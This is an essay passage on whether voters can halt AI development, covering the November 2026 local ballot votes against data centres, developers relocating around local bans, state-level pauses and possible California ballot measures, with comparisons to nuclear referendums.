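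Training a new leading model is much easier to stop than the use of an existing one. It takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, in buildings that are visible in satellite images and use as much electricity as a town. Only a few companies can afford it, and they depend on even fewer chip makers. A government that can license reactors could also license large training runs. Voters therefore have more power over future models than over those already in use, though this power will weaken as computing gets cheaper.

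Even a data centre is easier to move than a reactor. Chips and other computing equipment usually make up more than half the cost of an AI data centre, and the owner can install them in another building. Location also matters less, because engineers in San Francisco can direct a training run in Texas, while a power station needs a grid to reach its customers. So a community that refuses a data centre destroys less of the project's value than Austrians did by refusing Zwentendorf, and the developer has less reason to give up.

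### Stopping while others continue

Italy closed its reactors and bought electricity from France and Switzerland. A country that stopped developing AI could likewise go on using foreign models. It would lose the profits, jobs and taxes that AI companies bring, and most of its influence over how those companies build and test their models. It would also depend on foreign suppliers, who could raise prices or cut off access, as Russia did with gas in 2022. Open-weight models offer some protection because downloaded copies keep working, but those copies would gradually fall behind newer models.

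These losses would be small for most countries because they have no company that trains leading models. Austria could ban such training and lose almost nothing, but the ban would prevent very little training.

The United States, by contrast, has most of the leading AI companies. If it alone stopped developing AI, the world's most capable models would stop improving for a while. But Chinese companies are only months behind. If they were eight months behind and kept up their pace, they would catch up in eight months and be sixteen months ahead after two years. They might progress more slowly without American models to learn from, but Americans would probably still end up importing AI from their main rival.

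That would matter most if better AI gives a country a military lead. French reactors gave France no power to defeat Italy, and the electricity Italians bought from France was as good as their own. But a government would not sell its best military AI to a rival, so a country that had stopped could not rely on imports. It would risk its security as well as some of its income, and AI would come closer to meeting the conditions of the restricted claim.

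Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate in AI. Germany and Italy closed all their power reactors without affecting the American nuclear weapons on their soil. But the same AI model can write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in an enemy's computers. A government that feared falling behind might exempt its armed forces from a ban, or ask parliament to lift it.

How much this weakens the case for a vote depends on how useful a short lead would be. Armies take years to adopt new equipment, and a country with nuclear weapons can deter an attack even if its software is worse. Voters could also approve a stop that took effect only when rival countries accepted the same limits. Inspectors could easily find large data centres, but they would also have to establish what the chips inside were doing, which is much harder.

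### The data-centre votes of November 2026

Voters have come closest to a referendum on AI in a series of American votes on data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states on 3 November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Fortune counted 45, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). In both counts, all but one went against the industry.

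The table follows the breakdown in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026), an article for the election site Ballotpedia.

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centres | 5 | Approved |
| Ban on large data centres, or with some exceptions | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
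| Non-binding statement against data centres | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement in favour | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning, land use or terms for particular sites | 6 | Rejected |
| Review of large projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Rejected |

Only 20 of the 41 data center measures were bans or moratoriums, and nine had no legal force. Mahoney (2026) therefore overstated the results in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* by writing that voters everywhere except Harwood banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

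The places that voted did not represent the country as a whole. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), and citizens rather than officials started more than half of all the measures. But opposition was also widespread elsewhere. In an Associated Press survey of the November electorate, cited in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026), about three in four voters opposed a new data centre in their community.

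Many of the winning margins were large. In Wilmington, Ohio, roughly 80 percent of voters rejected each of the city's four proposals to rezone land for data centres, according to The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026). In the Ohio village of Perry, more than 87 percent voted to require developers of very large data centres to provide financial guarantees in order to get certain tax breaks.

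Other measures require votes on later projects. Grove City, Ohio, will hold a vote on any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts of power or use more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters must approve any project costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site.

Eight Ohio towns banned data centres above 25 megawatts. An AI chip needs very roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so a site within the limit could hold perhaps 12,000 to 17,000 chips. That is enough for many ordinary uses, including running AI models for customers, but companies now train leading models on more than 100,000 chips.

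The vote in Harwood, North Dakota, was a weak victory for the industry. Voters there rejected, by 325 to 105, a measure requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large projects (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The measure would not have affected the data centre that Applied Digital was already building in the town. The mayor, who opposed the measure, said it would also have covered other businesses and cost too much for such a small town. A supporter of the measure said the speed of the existing project had "blindsided" residents.

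### What voters objected to

Voters complained mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres at almost every door. Others worried about noise from cooling systems and generators, or the land the buildings would take. Some activists objected that companies were choosing poor and mostly Black communities, and pointed to the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI data centre in Memphis.

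These are complaints about having a data centre nearby. Opponents of nuclear power had local complaints too, such as the Wyhl winegrowers' fear of steam, but they also objected to the technology itself because of accidents and waste. A data-centre developer can answer many of its neighbours' objections by paying for its own power supply and using less water. According to Kump, OpenAI has adopted terms under which the developer pays for grid improvements and makes no secret deals with local officials. If such terms become common, some of the opposition may disappear without any change in how companies develop AI.

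Some people may have voted against data centres because they fear or dislike AI, but no one can tell from the ballots how many did. Kump notes that people keep using AI even as they reject data centres. Adobe expected AI tools to send 159 percent more visitors to American shopping sites this Thanksgiving than last.

### Which projects stopped

In Oregon, a city near Toledo, Ohio, 60.7 percent voted to ban data centres above 25 megawatts, and within days Vantage Data Centers said its project there would not go ahead as proposed. AIStockWire's *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (2026) found less certain effects elsewhere. Piqua had signed agreements for a Meta project before the vote, and it is unclear whether the ban covers that project. Trenton's ban does not apply to an 18-building Amazon site just outside the city limits. Granville passed its ban with 82 percent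 of the vote, although nobody had proposed a data centre there.

An earlier vote also came after the developer had left. In June 2026 Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, became the first American city to ban data centres by popular vote. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reports that the ban passed by 10,321 votes to 1,362 and that only another vote can lift it. The Real Deal's *Data center developers ousted from Monterey Park as voters approve permanent ban* (2026) reports that the developer, HMC Capital, had dropped its plans that spring. Opposition may have driven it away before the ballot, but the vote itself only made it harder for another developer to come.

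Some campaigns have targeted public funding for data centres rather than their construction. In April, 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, supported requiring a vote on special tax districts worth more than 10 million dollars, which cities can use to help finance data centres. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) described this as the first ballot measure of its kind. Clarksville, Arkansas, will hold two votes this December on bonds for data centres. Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on a data centre ban the same month.

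### How a rejected data centre moves next door

Boulder City, Nevada, shows how easily a developer can go around a local refusal. In early 2026, Townsite Solar 2 wanted to lease 88.5 acres from the city for a data centre. Residents put up hundreds of hand-painted signs, and the planning commission voted six to one to recommend rejection. Meanwhile, the company applied to the Bureau of Land Management, which manages most federal land, for permission to build on 80 acres next door. *Boulder City Data Center Fight Shifts To Federal Land* (Sheehan, 2026) reports that the bureau agreed on 26 June and that the company withdrew its application to the city. The city stood to lose up to 2.3 million dollars a year in rent, taxes and fees, and would still have a data centre beside it.

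One resident had compared the dispute to Boulder City's ban on gambling. The town forbids casinos although they are lucrative, and people who want one can drive five minutes up the road. Pushing development elsewhere is acceptable to someone who mainly wants to protect the town's character, but it does nothing to slow AI.

Opponents then appealed. On 1 September a federal appeals board halted construction because the bureau had relied on an old environmental study of a solar project, according to *Appeal Halts Public Lands Data Center in Nevada Before Construction Begins* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the groups that brought the appeal. In November, Boulder City's voters refused to allow data centres on another area of city land. KSBY's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026) reports that the federal project was still in dispute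 on 2 December. As in West Germany, opponents gained time because of a legal fault that the government may be able to correct with a new study.

Developers turned away by one community can build in another. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said investment would go "to other communities that have not shut themselves off". A 2025 West Virginia law exempts approved data centres from county and town rules, including zoning and noise limits. Italy's parliament passed a similar law for reactors in 1983, and voters repealed it four years later, but West Virginians cannot put a repeal on the ballot themselves. The Bureau of Land Management is considering at least 35 applications related to data centres in six western states. In Louisiana, Meta is spending more than 50 billion dollars on a campus in a parish where nearly a quarter of residents are poor.

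State governments could have a much larger effect than towns. According to Kump, the research firm Cleanview estimates that about 40 percent of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States is in states whose newly elected governors promised to stop or pause construction. One of them, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in Texas in January 2027 and wants to halt approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents. Cleanview thinks this could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned projects, about 126 times the capacity of Zwentendorf. The real figure is probably much lower, because developers often propose more sites than they intend to build.

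Such a pause might last only a few months, but a conditional stop can last for decades, as California's 1976 law on new reactors did.

So far, though, these votes limit where companies can build but do not pause AI. None of the 3 November measures stopped a company from training a more capable model in a place that allows it. If enough states refused data centres, sites and electricity might become scarce and expensive, and progress might slow. Lawsuits and stricter rules raised the cost of reactors in a similar way. Companies would still decide how to use the data centres they had, and might shift some computing from serving customers to training.

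### Whether anyone has voted on AI itself

No electorate appears to have voted on whether companies may develop more capable AI, and no proposal for such a vote seems to have come close to reaching a ballot. Proposals about AI products have got further. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, merged their rival proposals for a California ballot measure. The proposals dealt with protecting young chatbot users and would not have limited the training of AI models.

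Citizens can most easily force a national vote in countries such as Switzerland and Italy, but neither is home to a company that trains the most capable AI models. Nearly all of those companies are in the United States and China, which do not hold national referendums.

California may be the best place to try a ballot measure, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there and citizens can put laws on the state ballot. A measure could forbid training runs that use more than a set amount of computing, much as the Ohio bans set a limit on electricity. But companies already train models in other states, so the law would also have to cover people in California who direct training runs elsewhere. The companies could move those people, or argue in court that one state may not control business in the others. Congress could also override the law.

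Companies can also hold back a model without any vote. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI gave up income from a product it had already paid to develop, which shows that a company can choose not to release a model it could sell.

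No movement forced that decision. Public concern about AI had risen sharply that month, which may have made OpenAI more cautious, but OpenAI set the standards itself and can change them. The sacrifice was also brief, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, only weeks after it had planned to release the one it shelved.
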